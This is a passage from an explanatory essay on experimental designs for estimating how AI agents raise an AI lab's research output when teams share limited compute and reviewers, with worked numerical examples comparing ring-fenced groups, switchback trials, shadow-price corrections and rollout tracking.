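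Liu and colleagues assume that a smaller market behaves like the full one. This is more plausible for a website with millions of members than for a lab with ten teams. For instance, splitting the review queue doubles the mean time in review for teams without tools, from 0.33 days to 0.67, even though they submit no more work than before. An experiment that needs six units of compute also cannot run in either half of the lab. The lab could leave its largest runs out of the trial, but the result would then apply only to smaller experiments.

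The method also requires that nothing else passes between the groups. If shared code and findings would raise every team's output by 20% at full rollout, the whole-lab effect is 1.70. Ring-fencing the chips still gives a contrast of 1.41, because both groups benefit from the same shared code. Separate codebases would prevent this sharing, but teams would then have to repeat each other's fixes for months.

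Ten teams are also too few for a precise answer. Suppose output varies between teams by about 30% for reasons unrelated to the tools. With five teams in each group, a measured contrast of 1.41 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.97 to 2.05, which includes both no effect and the uncorrected contrast. With 50 teams in each group, the interval would run from about 1.26 to 1.59. Records of each team's output before the trial would narrow it further.

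### Varying the treated share

Researchers can also treat a different share of people in each of several separate groups, then compare the groups. The French job-placement experiment did this by drawing a share at random for each local labour market. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2024) explain in *Exploiting Neighborhood Interference with Low Order Interactions under Unit Randomized Design* that this approach suits populations in which people affect others in their own group, such as a household or a city, but nobody outside it.

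All the teams in a lab with one compute pool can affect each other, so the lab is a single group and has only one treated share at a time. If that share is 0.5, teams with the tools produce 1.63 and teams without them produce 0.82, but the lab can't observe the 1.41 that each team would produce if all had the tools or the 1.00 if none did. Leaving the share to chance would hardly help, because if the lab flipped a coin for each of its ten teams, all ten would get the tools once in 1,024 attempts on average.

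A large lab could create separate groups by dividing its pool. Suppose it forms five divisions, each with two teams and two units of compute, and equips both teams in some divisions, one team in others and none in the rest:

| Teams with tools in the division | Output of a team with tools | Output of a team without tools |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 of 2 | 1.63 | 0.82 |
| 2 of 2 | 1.41 | – |

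Comparing fully equipped divisions with unequipped ones gives the whole-lab effect of 1.41. The middle row also shows how much teams without tools lose when they share chips with an equipped team, which a simple split into two groups cannot show. These teams produce 0.82, compared with 1.00 when they don't share chips with an equipped team.

However, the divisions are even smaller than the two halves of a ring-fenced lab, so fewer experiments fit into each one. There are also few divisions, which limits the accuracy of the estimate. Its variance is inversely proportional to the number of groups, so halving the typical error takes four times as many groups. Cortez and colleagues warn that even populations with clear divisions may not have enough groups for an accurate estimate.

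The groups could be separate companies, since each has its own chips and reviewers. But companies differ in many ways, and some would have to agree to work without AI tools while their competitors used them.

### Switching the tools on and off

A lab can avoid having two groups by giving every team the tools for a while and then taking them away from all of them. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020) study this approach in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, using the example of a ride-hailing company that wants to test new fares. If only some drivers in a city get the new fares, they may affect what the other drivers do. The company therefore treats the whole city as one unit and repeatedly chooses at random which fares apply.

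In the example lab, if each month's output depended only on that month's tools, output per team would be 1.41 in months with tools and 1.00 in months without them. The comparison would include the effect of competition for chips and reviewers, because all ten teams would have the tools at once. If the agents used 0.2 units per team, the ratio of the two outputs would fall from 1.41 to 1.26.

But a month's output also depends on what happened earlier. Researchers may spend October analysing experiments that agents set up in September. Bojinov and colleagues call this a carry-over effect. Suppose half of the gain depends on having the tools in the current month and half on having had them the month before:

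| Tools last month | Tools this month | Output per team |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1.00 |
| No | Yes | 1.21 |
| Yes | No | 1.21 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.41 |

A lab that switched the tools on and off every month would measure a speed of 1.21 both with and without them, and conclude that they had no effect. If it switched every two months, it would measure 1.31 with the tools and 1.10 without, a ratio of 1.19. It would get the correct ratio, 1.41, if it switched every two months and ignored the first month after each switch.

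*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) analyses this remedy, which statisticians call a burn-in period, in a model where the effects of earlier periods fade. Halving the typical error requires an experiment at least eight times as long with the standard analysis, but slightly more than four times as long with a burn-in period.

Even so, a lab would need a very long experiment. Bojinov and colleagues find that the best schedule is to flip a fair coin at intervals about as long as the carry-over, with a longer first and last interval. More frequent flips leave too few stretches free of carry-over, and less frequent flips give too few independent comparisons. If the effect of new fares lasts two hours, a two-week experiment has room for 166 flips. If the effect of AI tools lasts two months, a one-year experiment has room for four, at the start of months 1, 5, 7 and 9, and fitting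 in 166 would take 28 years. With four flips, there is a one-in-eight chance that all of them land the same way, which would leave the lab with nothing to compare.

Liu and colleagues found this weakness in practice, even with advertising. For effects that splitting the budgets would detect 80% of the time, switching the whole market back and forth would have had only about a 5% chance of detection, no higher than its false alarm rate.

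The outcome is also hard to measure month by month. A natural measure is algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given capability level. If efficiency triples in a year without the tools, it improves by 9.6% in a typical month. If progress is proportional to research output, the tools would raise the monthly improvement to 13.8%. A lab would have trouble seeing this difference in a single month, especially since a new method can take much longer than that to reach a finished model.

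Some effects of the tools are also permanent. If an agent makes the lab's software faster, it stays faster after the agent is gone, so the lab gets more done in later months without tools than it would if it had never had them. If shared code gives a permanent 20% gain, months with and without tools improve by the same factor, and the lab measures a speedup of 1.41 instead of 1.70.

Researchers' expectations can cause the opposite error. Bojinov and colleagues assume that future assignments do not affect present outcomes, which is reasonable when passengers do not know the next hour's fares. But participants in METR's second trial held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Researchers who expect to get their agents back next month may do the same, which would make the months without tools look unusually bad.

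### Charging teams for the compute they take

A lab can let chips move between teams and correct the comparison afterwards. In the square-root lab at half rollout, subtracting the value of each team's compute from its output reduced the difference between teams from 0.82 to 0.41, which is the correct gain per team.

In the simplest case, only a tiny fraction of a large lab's teams have tools. A team that gets them ends up with two units of compute instead of one, and its output rises from 1.0 to √(2 × 2) = 2.0. The extra unit would have added 0.5 to output elsewhere, because that is the shadow price of compute at the start of the rollout. The lab's total output therefore rises by only 0.5, half of the team's gain.

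Multiplying that gain by the number of teams would predict a 50% rise at full rollout, but the correct figure is 41%. Measuring at half rollout largely avoids this error, because the first teams add more than the middle team and the last teams add less.

*Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias via Shadow Prices* proves a similar result for marketplaces that match customers with suppliers by computer. If the treatment changes demand in the same direction for every type of customer, comparing the two groups directly overstates the size of the effect in a large market. If the groups are also the same size, correcting for shadow prices gives a less biased estimate.

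In the paper's example, customers compete for six suppliers, whose services are worth 2, 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1⁄16. A promotion would raise demand from 1.5 customers to 5.5 if everyone received it. The platform always uses the most valuable suppliers first, so most of the extra customers get the less valuable ones:

| | Gain from treating everyone |
|---|---|
| Correct figure | 1.4 |
| Plain comparison at half rollout | 4.1 |
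| Comparison using the shadow price | 1.0 |

The plain comparison values each extra customer at the average value of a match, about 1.04, while the shadow price uses the value of the last match, ¼. Here the shadow price overcorrects, but its error is much smaller than the plain comparison's.

The proof does not carry over directly to a lab. It assumes that the treatment brings in more customers without changing what each match is worth, and that matching does not depend on who received the treatment. AI tools change what a team can do with a chip, and a committee that allocates compute may know which teams have the tools. If managers allocate chips by seniority or habit, there is also no single price to subtract.

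Marketplace software calculates shadow prices as a by-product of matching customers and suppliers. A lab could estimate its shadow price of compute by giving a few randomly chosen teams a little more compute. Before the rollout, 10% more compute would raise a team's output by 4.9%, which implies a shadow price of about 0.49. But if output varies by 30% between teams, the lab would need about 600 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

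### Tracking total output

The simplest approach is to record the lab's total output before the rollout and track how it changes. In the square-root lab, average output per team rises from 1.00 to 1.05 when one team in ten has the tools, 1.22 when half do and 1.41 when all do. Moving chips between teams doesn't distort this measurement, because the total includes both the teams that gain chips and the teams that lose them.

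Yu and colleagues show that a trial on part of a population can give an unbiased estimate of the effect of treating everyone if the researchers know average outcomes before the trial, even if they do not know who affects whom. The method assumes that each additional treated person adds a fixed amount to other people's outcomes, regardless of who else has been treated. The total gain is then proportional to the share of people treated, so dividing the gain so far by that share gives the gain from treating everyone.

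In the square-root lab, the line bends slightly. A 4.9% gain with one team in ten extrapolates to 49% at full rollout, and a 22.5% gain at half rollout extrapolates to 45%. Both are fairly close to the correct 41%. If the agents use 0.2 units of compute per team, extrapolating from half rollout gives 32%, while the correct figure is 26%.

The method can fail badly if a bottleneck appears late. Yu and colleagues say their assumption does not hold when effects level off or appear only above some minimum number of treated people. In the review example, finished work rises by 40% when four of the ten teams have tools. A straight line would predict that finished work doubles once all ten teams have them, but reviewers can finish only 43% more work than at the start.

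The early change is also small compared with other changes in a lab's output. If the compute pool doubles every seven months, the square-root lab's output rises by about 5% a month without any tools. One month of new chips would hide the effect of equipping the first team. Even with a fixed pool, if each team's output fluctuates by 30% from month to month, the average of ten teams fluctuates by about 9%. Halfway through the rollout, the effect is easier to see, but the lab has had more time to change in other ways.

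A phased rollout can provide better evidence if the order has nothing to do with the teams themselves. Paskov and colleagues suggest using rollouts where infrastructure or location determines who gets access first. A lab could also draw the order at random rather than starting with the teams keenest on AI.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also worried that the AI system can change during a study. In a year-long rollout, the last teams may get much better tools than the first teams did, so the rise in output would reflect both wider access and better models. A lab that develops its own tools can use one version throughout the trial, but its researchers would then be working with an increasingly outdated model.

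### Errors that remain

The next table applies each method to three versions of the square-root lab, assuming perfect measurement and large enough groups. In the last column, shared code raises every team's output by up to 20%, in proportion to the lab's treated share:

| Method | Basic lab | Agents use 0.2 units per team | Shared code adds up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct whole-lab effect | 1.41 | 1.26 | 1.70 |
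| Uncorrected team contrast | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Ring-fenced groups | 1.41 | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| Divisions with different treated shares | 1.41 | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| Switching the whole lab | 1.41 | 1.26 | 1.41 to 1.70 |
| Charging for compute, at half rollout | 1.41 | 1.26 | 1.45 |
| Tracking the total, at half rollout | 1.45 | 1.32 | 1.69 |

Every method greatly reduces the error from competition for chips. Tracking the total is the only method that reliably includes the benefits of shared code, but it is also the one that new hardware or a change in staff can most easily distort.

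A lab could therefore ring-fence compute while also tracking its total output. With half its teams equipped and equal compute for each group, the average would be 1.21 without shared code and 1.33 with it. If the lab found a contrast of 1.41 but an average of 1.33, and could rule out other causes of the rise, it would have reason to think that teams without tools were also benefiting.

### Measuring labour and compute separately

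A lab could instead measure how its output depends on labour and compute, then calculate the effect of a full rollout. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each. This would be expensive, but large changes are much easier to detect than small ones. In the square-root lab, doubling a team's compute raises its output by 41%. If output varies by 30% between teams, the lab would need about 12 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect, compared with about 600 for a 10% increase in compute.

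Randomly moving researchers between teams would disrupt their work, so Cunningham and colleagues propose varying AI labour instead. A lab might double some teams' allowance for running agents while keeping their experimental compute fixed. The result would apply to a wider rollout only if extra agents help in the same way as more productive researchers. They might not, because agents may be much better at writing code than at choosing experiments.

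Their cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, or with both. The answers would depend on what kind of lab they work in:

| Type of lab | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Twice both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root lab (σ = 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Equal weights, σ = 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Labour weight of one third, σ = 1 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
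| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| σ = 1, diminishing returns to scale | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.74 |

The first answer is itself an estimate of the whole-lab effect of tools that double labour, before counting the compute the agents use. The question holds compute fixed, so a manager should not count chips her team might take from other teams.

Without the question about doubling both inputs, the second and last rows would be almost impossible to tell apart. The product of the first two answers equals the third when σ is 1 and is less than the third when σ is below 1. In the second row, the product is 1.33 × 1.33 = 1.78, well below the 2.00 for doubling both inputs. In the last row, it matches the 1.74 for doubling both.

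Managers would have to answer precisely for this to work, since the first two rows differ by only 0.08. Few have seen their team's compute double while its staff stayed the same. Their answers would still help rule out extremes. If most managers expected a large gain from more researchers with no extra chips, fixed proportions would be hard to defend.

### What to publish with a team contrast

Many labs will only ever have a simple comparison between teams with and without AI tools. Outsiders could still make reasonable use of it if the lab also published the share of teams that had the tools, the rule for allocating compute, how much compute each group used and how long work waited in queues.

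The compute figures matter most. In the square-root lab, the whole-lab effect equals the contrast divided by the square root of the compute ratio, which is compute per team with tools divided by compute per team without them. Under the first-come rule, for example, a contrast of 2.45 and a compute ratio of 3 give 2.45/√3 = 1.41. If managers favour teams without tools, a contrast of 1.00 and a ratio of ½ give 1.00/√½ = 1.41.

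Readers who prefer a different labour weight a in the Cobb-Douglas function can divide the contrast by the compute ratio raised to the power 1 − a. If a is one third, for example, a contrast of 2.0 and a compute ratio of 2 imply a whole-lab effect of 2.0 / 2^(2/3), or about 1.26.

The lab should list experimental compute and the agents' inference compute separately, because the correction above uses only experimental compute. If use per team stayed the same, the agents' share of the pool at full rollout would be roughly their current share divided by the treated share.

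The lab's rule for allocating compute helps readers judge whether the compute figures will still hold after its next budget round. A lab that reserved chips should also say whether the agents ran on those chips or on a shared pool.

Queue times show whether the lab was close to a limit that the contrast cannot reveal. In the review example, the contrast is 2.0 whether one team or four teams have tools, but the mean time in review is 0.43 days with one team and five days with four. Boutilier and colleagues recommend that medical trials report comparable figures whenever a treatment depends on limited staff. They cite a trial of a support programme for heart attack survivors, which found no effect on whether patients took their medication or returned to hospital. A later analysis found that limited capacity had affected when staff contacted patients who stopped taking their medication, and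 that patients who got help quickly were more likely to start again.
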